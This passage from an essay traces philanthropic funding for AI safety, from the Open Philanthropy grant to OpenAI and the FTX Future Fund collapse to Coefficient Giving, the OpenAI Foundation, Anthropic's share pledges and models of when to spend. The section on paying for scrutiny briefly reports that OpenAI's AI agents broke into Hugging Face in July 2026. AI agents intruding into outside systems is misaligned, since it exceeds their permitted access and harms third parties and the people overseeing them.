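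The grant to OpenAI paid $10 million a year, almost as much as the entire field expected to spend in 2017. Critics argue that it helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated AI in general. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for the grant, answered them in an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. He saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the money. He thought it would probably have raised its next round of funding a little sooner, or its original donors would have given more.

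A critic replied that AI research depends on luck, like drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing an impressive system, thirty extra draws would give a laboratory with no other money a 26 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). A laboratory that already had $100 million would go from about 63 to 73 per cent, and one with $1 billion would gain almost nothing. How strong the criticism is therefore depends on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere. Moskovitz rejected the analogy because he had sat on the board of another AI laboratory, Vicarious, and seen investors pay for a good story and modest progress.

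Moskovitz had an interest in defending the grant, but he is probably right about the money. By 2017 OpenAI had famous founders, excellent researchers and promises of far more than $30 million. The defence is weaker for DeepMind. In 2010 few investors wanted to pay for an attempt at human-level AI, and an introduction to one who did may have saved the founders a long search. Google's later interest suggests they might well have found another investor eventually, but a delay of a year or two is plausible.

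The defence also does not answer Hoffman's (2017) objection in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Hoffman argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it was instead getting the endorsement of the best-known donor in AI safety. That endorsement may have helped it recruit people who would otherwise have avoided a company racing to build powerful AI. Nobody has measured this effect, but a donor cannot rule it out by showing that the company had other sources of cash.

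The benefits are just as hard to establish. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at an important early stage, according to *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety, but admitted it was hard to show what would have happened without him. The grant may have changed very little, for better or worse.

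### Cryptocurrency and the FTX Future Fund

From 2017, some of the largest gifts came from people who had become rich through cryptocurrency. MIRI's income more than doubled that year, to $5.9 million, as cryptocurrency prices rose, but it spent only $2.1 million because it could not hire suitable researchers quickly enough. In 2021 it received another $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and about $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

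In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, twice as much as Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk by 2023. At the 2019 rate of spending, this would have funded the whole field for over 16 years. It had little effect on the work done by 2022 because no organisation could have used so much money well in so short a time.

The FTX Future Fund, by contrast, moved quickly. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it in February 2022, and by August it had promised roughly $32 million for AI safety, close to what Open Philanthropy gave in an average year. The largest grants included $5 million for Ought, a non-profit developing an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for a mathematician at Cornell to work on alignment theory. For a few months the field appeared to have a second major donor, and people made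 plans on that basis.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Some grantees never received their money, and others had to return it because the bankruptcy process could reclaim payments that FTX had made in the previous three months. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Paying grants several years in advance or insisting that grantees find other donors would not have reduced the damage much. The fraud also deceived professional investors, and the field was small and had few other donors. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, nineteen days after FTX's bankruptcy.

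## AI risk from 2023 to 2026, after wide recognition

After ChatGPT came out, public discussion of the dangers of AI grew quickly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain hosted a summit of governments on AI safety that November, and several countries set up institutes to test new models.

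The institutes had to find hundreds of people who understood the technology and would accept a government salary. According to 80,000 Hours' guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, many came from non-profits, where they had gained experience through fellowships and research programmes funded by donors. The guide's author used to work for Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so the account is likely to favour donors. If it is right, early donors had paid to train some experts by the time governments wanted them, much as Carnegie had by 1991, but too few to meet the demand.

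### Grants from 2024 to 2026

Philanthropic money grew more slowly than public interest. Open Philanthropy spent $40 million on technical safety research in 2024, the second year after ChatGPT. In late 2025 it was on track to spend over $130 million that year, according to Mox's *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau*, a notice for a San Francisco event. Those figures exclude its grants for policy work and for training people. 80,000 Hours reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million in total for AI safety in 2025 and planned to give over $1 billion in 2026.

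| Period | Coverage | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | All donors, AI safety | About $9 million |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy, technical research only | $40 million |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy, technical research only | Over $130 million (expected) |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, all AI safety work | Over $400 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, all AI safety work | About $1 billion (planned) |
| All years to mid-2026 | All donors, AI safety | Under $5 billion (estimate) |

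Coefficient gave more for AI in 2025 than the roughly $330 million it had given in total up to 2023. Its giving to all causes in 2025 was a little over $1 billion (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), so AI received roughly two-fifths. If the plan for 2026 holds, AI will receive about as much that year as all causes did in 2025.

The all-time figure is a guess at an upper limit, and the true total may be much lower. Coefficient's known grants come to about $1.2 billion: $330 million up to 2023, $400 million in 2025 and perhaps $500 million in the first half of 2026, if it spent evenly through the year. That sum leaves out 2024, but even with an allowance for that year, the total would be near $5 billion only if other donors had given more than twice as much as Coefficient.

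Either figure is small compared with total spending on AI. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) cites estimates that this spending would exceed $1 trillion in 2026. At that rate, two days of spending on AI would equal all the money philanthropists have ever given to AI safety.

### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26 per cent of the company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets.

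Its grants have been far smaller. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. Observer, a news site, identified two safety grants in that total: $1 million for an AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for research at Berkeley, together about a quarter of the money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had created the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, and it had only a little over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

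The OpenAI Foundation's giving rose to about $41 million in 2025, but safety research got little or none of the increase. Almost all the money, $40.5 million, went to 208 community organisations. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press story, lists the grants' purposes as teaching people about AI, strengthening civic life and creating economic opportunity.

The larger sums are promises. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience" (reducing the technology's risks), but gave no deadline, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) noted. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months, meeting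 that target early, and had paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost, a Chinese business news site.

How much of this is for safety depends on what counts. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme, which covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, young people's use of AI, and "model safety", meaning people's control over the systems themselves. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was completing grants worth more than $130 million, with more to follow. If all $130 million counts as safety, it is 13 per cent of the year's $1 billion. If only model safety counts and the four areas share the money equally, the figure is about $33 million, or 3 per cent. That is less than the $50 million the foundation gave to 163 community non-profits in October, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

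An equal split is only an assumption, and the later resilience grants may look different. Zaremba also defends the breadth, saying that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, whereas the foundation now sees alignment as one part of a larger problem. That is a reasonable position for anyone who fears that people will use AI to make a pathogen. But a reader who takes "$25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases" for an AI safety budget will overestimate the safety funding many times over.

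If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, the 5 per cent rule would require it to spend about $8 billion a year from its $167 billion in assets. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it is exempt because it still qualifies as a public charity. Its $1 billion is about 0.6 per cent of its assets. However, most of those assets are a stake in an unlisted company, which the foundation cannot spend like cash.

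### The Anthropic pledges and Hewlett's grant

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The company has also promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Cyprus Mail's *Musk pledges $18bn in SpaceX shares to US children* (2026) valued this promise at around $54 billion in late November, but that figure seems to leave out shares that employees and others have the right to receive later. Including those shares raised the company's valuation by about a third, which would have made the 5 per cent worth roughly $70 billion.

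Employees' donations may matter sooner than the founders'. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, many of whom will become millionaires, and the company adds shares of its own when they donate theirs. But many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will probably use donor-advised funds, which Karnofsky once recommended to people who wanted to wait before giving. Donors get the tax relief when they pay into the fund, and the money can then stay there for years.

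None of these promises is specifically for AI safety. The Treasury secretary said that at least one Anthropic co-founder planned to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for American children. In November 2026, Elon Musk and SpaceX announced that they would give those children shares worth $18 billion. Musk's $10 million gift in 2015 was the largest AI safety had received at that time. Charities that work on poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for the new donors. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected much more money for such work.

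Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, has estimated that the leading AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, or about 6 per cent of what Americans gave to all charities in 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave a similar figure of about $40 billion in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Ben Smith, 2026). If a tenth of Ransohoff's figure went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.7 billion a year, nearly four times what Coefficient planned for 2026. A hundredth would be $370 million, less than Coefficient gave in 2025. Hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI worry about the risks, according to 80,000 Hours, but nobody knows how they will divide their money.

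The owners of AI wealth may also not give it away at all. Benjamin Soskis, the historian who studied the Nunn-Lugar Act, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects people with AI wealth to give faster, because they feel both the promise and the danger of what they are building.

Hewlett's $100 million commitment, announced in July 2026, is tiny by comparison. It averages $20 million a year for AI, biotechnology and quantum computing combined. It is interesting mainly because Hewlett is an old general-purpose foundation and made the commitment three years after the warnings of 2023.

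| Source | Promised or planned | Held | Approved or paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | About $1 billion in 2026 | Not stated | Over $400 million paid in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | $25 billion, no deadline | $167 billion at end of 2025 | $1 billion approved by December 2026, several hundred million paid |
| Anthropic's founders, all causes | 80% of equity, $112 billion | About $140 billion | Not known |
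| Anthropic's company fund, all causes | 5% of shares, about $54 billion | Not stated | Not known |
| Hewlett, three technologies | $100 million over five years | Not stated | Not known |

### Too few people to give the money away

Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world choose AI safety grants, according to Julian Hazell (2026) in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. Luke Muehlhauser, now a managing director at Coefficient, blamed this shortage for much of the delay in spending. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posted in May under the name lukeprog (2026), he wrote that a new grantmaker would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually stay unspent for another year. At those rates, 10 to 33 new grantmakers could distribute $1 billion in a year.

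The work takes so long because Coefficient's staff increasingly decide what the field lacks, look for people to build it and help them start, instead of only reading applications. In May, their list of gaps included a credible scorecard of AI companies, more independent auditors and technology for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement. This work takes far more staff time per dollar than answering a proposal or renewing a grant, and Coefficient closed one of its open calls to make room for it.

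How quickly a funder responds can determine whether a project starts. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, described two researchers who were leaving a large AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient gave them the money to start an organisation, and Brewer thinks it would probably have lost them if it had answered more slowly.

Muehlhauser's post was advertising jobs, and some readers did not believe him. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He had sometimes worked for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes millions of dollars by hiring people for a month or two to choose grants. He asked why Coefficient could not copy this method if it worked, and whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it did not.

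Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It might want other donors so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient. It might have a use for more money, but not one good enough to meet Coefficient's standard. It might have discovered a new need since its last grant, or be waiting for Coefficient's staff to review its renewal. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of Alexander's five.

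The last two reasons support Muehlhauser's complaint about staff. But Coefficient chose the standard itself. It could probably have given away another $50 million within weeks by accepting smaller benefits or checking less carefully, and a commenter, Buhl, asked why it didn't. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

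Marcus Abramovitch calculated that if 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and 50 chose grants, there were 28 workers for each grantmaker, or about three organisations of ordinary size. Many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grant. A Coefficient employee replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the calculation left out everyone who would join the field if paid. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and wrote that if there was money but too few projects, perhaps some grantmakers should leave to run projects.

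That suggestion has some merit, because founders are scarce as well. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that the organization had too few grantmakers, but he was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. More money does not quickly increase the number of people who can run a new laboratory. Nuclear security had the opposite problem in 2026, with more good proposals than money to fund them.

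Applicants were irritated that organisations kept announcing a desperate need for people and then rejecting nearly everyone who applied. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient had hired several successful grantmakers straight from university, but could take only as many beginners as its experienced staff could manage. A later commenter pointed out that all of his examples had attended Harvard or Oxford. The shortage seems to be of people whom a few funders trust with tens of millions of dollars.

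This concentration also affects projects outside the main funder's plans. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post wanted to make grants for research on increasing human intelligence, which some people in AI safety consider an important alternative to relying on alignment research. The commenter had asked a couple of people whether it was worth applying to Coefficient and had not heard back. Unanswered messages are weak evidence, but applicants whom Coefficient turns down have few other funders to approach. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants probably totaled about a tenth of Coefficient's spending on AI.

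### Research against advocacy

After 2015, donors spent much more on research than on preparing the public or governments. Critics within effective altruism think donors still favor research, leaving too little money for people who lobby legislators or campaign for regulation. They concede that the movement chooses causes better than older foundations do, but think it chooses individual grants worse, partly because of who selects them.

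The way funders judge proposals gives the criticism some support. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers use rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, and seldom rely on detailed calculations. A grantmaker who has spent years in research will have better instincts about a research proposal than about a campaign in Congress, and will know more researchers to ask, which can affect grants even if the grantmaker doesn't dislike advocacy.

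The available spending figures do not show whether most of the money went to research. Technical research received only about $130 million of the $400 million or more that Coefficient gave for AI in 2025. The remaining $270 million or so paid for policy work and for training and recruiting people. But policy work includes think tank reports on regulation, which are also research. A fair test would separate the salaries of people who study policy from those of people who try to get it adopted, and Coefficient's totals combine them.

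Some of the money reached campaigners. According to 80,000 Hours, philanthropy supported the campaign that defeated a proposed ban on state AI laws in the United States. Its other examples of influential work are *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how the technology might develop, and a graph by the evaluation group METR showing the length of tasks AI can complete. These are research or writing, but both changed public discussion, as advocates also aim to do.

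Funders appear to consider political skill when they assess a policy proposal. According to the 80,000 Hours guide, grantmakers often remark that someone would not "come across well on Capitol Hill". American private foundations also have a legal reason to be cautious about such proposals, since they may not earmark grants for lobbying, though they can give general support to a charity that does some.

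Critics are probably right that AI donors were slow to pay for advocacy before 2023, but it is less clear that donors still neglect it. In 2026 Muehlhauser listed strategic communications and information security among the areas for which his team was developing plans.

### Paying for scrutiny with AI shares

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient helped to start and supports with a $36 million grant. Donors had funded this team of independent experts before the break-in, so it was ready to investigate.

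Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger's $40 billion a year depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The money to investigate AI companies would therefore rise and fall with the value of those companies.

The founders' pledge covers roughly 1.35 billion Anthropic shares, and its value fell from about $150 billion to $111 billion within five days of the company's stock market debut. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and were trading at $82 early on 24 November, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). That drop in the pledge's value is at least eight times what philanthropists had given for AI safety by the middle of the year.

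A founder who intends to give over several decades can ignore a week of losses, but a charity that has hired 30 people on the expectation of next year's grants cannot, as FTX's grantees discovered in 2022. Existing donors offer only partial protection because their wealth can fall at the same time. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, whose shares fell nearly 3 per cent on the Friday that Anthropic's fell 10 per cent. He and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic.

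If AI shares fall because AI has stopped improving, the need for safety work might fall along with the money, since powerful systems would be further away and the field would have longer to prepare. Likewise, rapid progress would make the danger more urgent and the donors richer. But shares also fall for many reasons that don't make the models safer. In November investors were worried about interest rates, opposition to data centres and whether the spending would ever pay off. A serious accident could be the worst case, since it might destroy the donors' fortunes just as demand for independent experts rose.

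Conflicts of interest would remain even if prices never fell. The OpenAI Foundation's board controls the company, and most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. If a new law reduced OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than it planned to give away in its first full year. That very likely affects, at least sometimes, how the foundation views people campaigning for such a law. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asked whether the foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI has also subpoenaed non-profit critics in litigation connected with its restructuring.

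The foundation has since recruited people with established reputations. Jacob Trefethen came from Coefficient to run its life sciences programme. In September Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of safety research, joined the board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. A director with his background can recognise good safety work and may insist on paying for it, but he cannot change what the foundation owns.

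Anthropic's employees will have a similar conflict of interest when they start to give. Coefficient wants somebody to build a credible scorecard of AI companies. If Anthropic shareholders paid for it, readers would have reason to doubt a high mark for Anthropic, and the evaluators might hesitate to publish a low one. Moskovitz and Tuna partly addressed this conflict in 2025 by moving their Anthropic stake into a non-profit, so that they would not profit personally. The charity holding the stake will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

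Donors can reduce both problems by selling their shares early and handing the proceeds to people who don't work for the company. Those whose shares are locked cannot sell before spring 2027, which is one argument for others to give sooner. Grantees can look for money elsewhere, and some already do, but there isn't much. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient had directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. That figure covers every cause, and some of those donors may also own AI shares. Hewlett's $20 million a year, which is divided among three technologies, equals about 2 per cent of what Coefficient planned to spend on AI in 2026.

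## Spending now or later

Donors who care about AI safety have a reason to give before Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, but they have also been advised to wait. In 2012, for example, Karnofsky suggested putting money in a donor-advised fund and giving it later. The choice depends on whether a dollar does more good this year than the same dollar plus its investment return could do later.

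### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

A field with few funders has better uses for the next dollar than a crowded one, because nobody has yet paid for the obvious projects. People and ideas also take years to mature. The Ford Foundation's 1973 grants created the Harvard centre that was ready when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Some opportunities are also brief. Congress was about to adjourn when Ashton Carter briefed the senators, and a study finished the following January would have missed the vote.

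A donor who waits can invest the money, which doubles in about fourteen years at 5 per cent after inflation. By then the donor may know whether the danger is real and have better projects to choose from. A donor who decided in 1986 to wait before funding work on the dangers of nanotechnology would still have the money and know that nobody has built a molecular assembler.

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sorted these considerations by type of work. Ord wrote about labour, but most of the argument also applies to the money that pays for it. Direct research suffers from what Ord called nearsightedness. Someone could spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then discover that another danger mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done now could easily have less than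 a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later.

Other work is worth more when done early. A field is easier to redirect before its direction is set, and people who train early have longer to use their skills. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that has to proceed in stages also needs an early start, though Ord was least certain about that. Ord recommended a decade spent mostly on setting direction, building skills and recruiting, with more of the research on particular dangers in the decades after.

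That schedule relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was that roughly human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The most prominent researchers' median was 2050. Ord therefore assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, so the decade for recruiting is over even on the old forecast.

One reader objected that a movement needs real research to gather around, since people who only discuss strategy attract others who like discussing strategy. Ord had partly allowed for this by writing that some early research might be necessary to find out whether a danger was credible and to interest academics. Drexler's failure to win over most chemists supports the reader's objection.

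### A worked example

Suppose a field spends $2 million this year and will spend $200 million in ten years. Spending on AI safety grew slightly faster than that after 2014. Suppose also that the value of one more dollar is one divided by the field's yearly spending in millions, so doubling the spending halves what the next dollar achieves.

- A dollar given now does 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 units of good.
- A dollar held for ten years at 5 per cent becomes $1.63 and does 1.63 ÷ 200 = 0.0081 units.

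The dollar given now does about 61 times as much as the dollar given later. Under this rule, a donor loses by waiting whenever the field's spending grows faster than the donor's investments, and here the field's spending grows by 58 per cent a year.

The result reverses when a field's funding is shrinking. Toma expected private funding for nuclear security to fall from $47 million a year to $42 million. A dollar held for five years during that decline would do about 43 per cent more good than one given at the start. Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist who helped to develop a fund designed to hold money for later giving, told Vox that the fund would do the most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding", as Inside Philanthropy reported.

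The figure of 61 also applies only to a small gift. A donor with $20 million would raise the field's spending from $2 million to $22 million, and each dollar would do less good than the one before. Adding up the value of every dollar gives ln(22 ÷ 2), or 2.4. Holding the money for ten years would give ln(232.6 ÷ 200), or 0.15. Giving now is still 16 times as good if the field can find people to spend the money on, which MIRI could not do in 2017.

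Suppose the danger has only a 5 per cent chance of being real, and the donor will find out in ten years. A dollar given today does 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 units of good on average. Doubt alone is not a reason to wait, because it also cuts the expected value of a held dollar by 95 per cent if that dollar can only go to the same danger. Waiting helps if the donor can spend the money on something else.

Suppose there will be another danger that is certainly real, and that its field spends *S* million dollars a year. The held dollar then does 1.63 ÷ *S* units of good. Waiting is better if this exceeds 0.025, which means the money must eventually go to something better than a certainly real danger whose field spends about $65 million a year. Nuclear security would qualify if its funding stayed near $42 million. If the alternative field spent only $20 million, the doubtful danger would need a probability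 above 16 per cent to justify giving now.

In the example, the answer arrives after ten years without anyone paying for it, but often somebody has to. Open Philanthropy, for instance, had to fund Esvelt's work on mirror bacteria. A donor with doubts may therefore do best to give a little now for an investigation and keep the rest.

The rule about yearly spending is also only an assumption. Even *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which defends waiting, concedes that no simple model or empirical finding describes how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

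### Preparing for AI that comes early

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) contains a similar rule. Cotton-Barratt suggested that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work on it adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to the total.

Cotton-Barratt used this to ask whether safety researchers should prepare for human-level AI within 20 years or for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. Almost everyone thought the later date more likely. But if AI came early, there would be less time to work on safety, so each contribution would be a larger share of the total. The comparison has three parts:

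*value of preparing for early AI ÷ value of preparing for later AI = (relative probability of early AI) × (relative usefulness of work done today) × (total work on later AI ÷ total work on early AI)*

The median guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, these guesses imply that extra work on early AI was about 3.3 times as valuable.

That calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and both efforts keep growing exponentially. A 1 per cent increase is then permanent, and it takes the least work where people have done the least. The researchers guessed that later AI had received three times as much work as early AI. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, making work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early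 AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results.

Only five to eight people supplied each guess, and they disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest answers in the first calculation gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Such a wide range supports only the modest conclusion that preparing for early AI was worth taking seriously even when it seemed unlikely.

Eleven of the twenty "early" years have now passed, and the probabilities look different. Someone who thinks human-level AI is as likely before 2035 as after it would replace 0.22 with 1. If nothing else has changed, the results become 15 and 3, both in favour of early AI. But far more people now work on the problem than people expected in 2015, so the estimate that later AI would receive ten times as much work is probably too high.

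### Patient and impatient donors

Donors also differ in how much they care about the future. A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit's value to someone falls with each year of delay. Trammell cites a survey of donors in effective altruism in which 44 per cent of 377 respondents did not value benefits less merely for coming later, while 10 per cent discounted them by 5 per cent a year or more.

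Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, revised in 2024, worked out what such differences imply. A donor who is alone in funding a cause should spend a constant share of the remaining money each year:

*share = (rγ − r + δ) ÷ γ*

Here *r* is the investment return, *δ* is the discount rate, and *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses value. If *γ* is 1, the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to current spending, as in the worked example. The investment return then cancels out and the share equals the discount rate, so a donor who discounts by 2 per cent spends 2 per cent a year. Higher returns increase the benefit of waiting, but they also leave more money for later years, which makes each later dollar less valuable. If *γ* is 2 and returns are 5 per cent, even a donor who does not discount should spend 2.5 per cent a year.

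A second donor changes the answer. In the simplest stable outcome, the impatient donor pays for everything until their money runs out, and the patient donor spends nothing before then. Suppose the two have equal fortunes, *γ* is 1, and the impatient donor discounts the future by 5 per cent a year and the patient donor by 1 per cent. Trammell's formula gives a wait for the patient donor of ln(1 + 5*e*^−0.8) ÷ 0.05, or about 24 years. If the patient donor has a tenth as much money as the other, the wait is 63 years. The impatient donor also gains by moving first, and can spend faster knowing that the patient donor will fund the later years.

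This makes minimum-spending laws, such as the 5 per cent rule for American foundations, very damaging for some donors. Trammell found that a small, patient donor among impatient ones would lose almost as much from a spending minimum as from confiscation of the whole fortune. Critics of donor-advised funds, which held almost $150 billion in the United States when Trammell was writing, regard the unspent money as hoarded. Some of it may belong to donors with good reasons to wait, but the balances alone can't distinguish them from donors who are slow and have no plan.

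The model suits a need that continues indefinitely, such as poverty relief, better than a danger that may peak in a particular decade. A constant discount rate can account for a steady yearly chance of disaster, but not for a deadline. In its introduction to an interview with Trammell, 80,000 Hours suggested that humanity might destroy itself before a patient donor spent anything, or become so rich that the gift no longer mattered.

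Bouchard (2025) added in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that recipients can also invest. Poor people who received $10 billion today could put it into the same index funds as the donor. A research group could likewise keep part of a gift in reserve, so money given early does not always have to be spent early.

The donors Trammell describes spend when others do not, which means waiting if a cause's current donors are in a hurry to spend. In AI safety, much of the money may come later, from people who cannot yet sell their shares, so by the same reasoning, a donor would spend early.

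### How fast to spend on AI safety

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a model with a deadline. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. In the model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influencing AI developers, then invests the rest.

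Returns diminish steeply. Doubling a year's spending on research adds only 23 per cent to that year's progress, and doubling spending on influence adds only 15 per cent. Influence also loses half its value in under three years and gets more expensive as competitors arrive. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60 per cent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015.

Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as preparedness grows. A computer searches for the spending plan that gives the highest value of

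*U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt*

where *p(t)* is how likely AGI is to arrive at time *t*, *Q(t)* is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and *d* is a discount of 2 per cent a year for other disasters. The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
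| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

"Easy" means a 25 per cent chance of a good outcome if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" means 10 per cent and "hard" 4 per cent. A hard problem starts on the flat part of the curve, where a little more preparation hardly helps. A funder with decades left does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part, but it doesn't have time to do that if AGI is due around 2030.

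Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent of their capital a year and concluded that this was too slow. Assuming a problem of medium difficulty and a median date of 2040, they estimated the best plan was about 15 per cent better than spending a constant 4 per cent a year.

The precise rates deserve little trust. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted to thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". It leaves out safety research that other people pay for, and its two authors expected this to be its biggest weakness. A reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought a 2 per cent discount rate was far too high, and a lower one would mean slower spending. When Cook later replaced the single guesses with ranges, the best constant spending rate was only 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate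 could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 per cent a year before then and 6 per cent after.

The pair also built an alternative model, in which people, skills and trust count as capital alongside money. In this model, the funder uses up about 3 per cent of its capital a year or less if AGI is due in 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10 per cent if it is due in 2030. Money spent on training researchers adds to this capital instead of reducing it, so a low rate need not mean low spending. The resulting advice, to build capacity first and draw on it as the danger approaches, is close to Ord's.

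Both models give no value to money left over after AGI arrives, which could bias them towards spending quickly. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* counts leftover money as useful and lets donors change their plans only once a decade. It still finds that donors should spend faster if AGI will arrive earlier.

The inputs soon went out of date. Cook and Corlouer published on 24 October 2022, and FTX went bankrupt 18 days later. Of the $32.3 billion they counted in the effective altruism community, $17 billion was Bankman-Fried's. They assumed that AI safety could draw on at least $4 billion, based on about 15 per cent of the total. The same share of what remained is $2.3 billion. They also estimated that the community's wealth was growing by 21 per cent a year, but without Bankman-Fried the figure is about 7 per cent. In their tests, halving the starting money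 lowers *U* by 31 per cent, and a poorer funder should save more.

Since then the money has probably grown again. If a tenth of what Anthropic's founders have pledged goes to AI safety, that tenth will be nearly three times the original $4 billion. Forecasts of AGI are also now generally earlier than the 2040 median that Cook took from the forecasting site Metaculus, which makes the top row of the table more relevant. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) calculated how much a funder gains by noticing such a change. A funder that goes from being nearly certain of a medium wait to being nearly certain of a short one does 40 per cent better if it adjusts its spending. Adjusting in the other direction gains 20 per cent.

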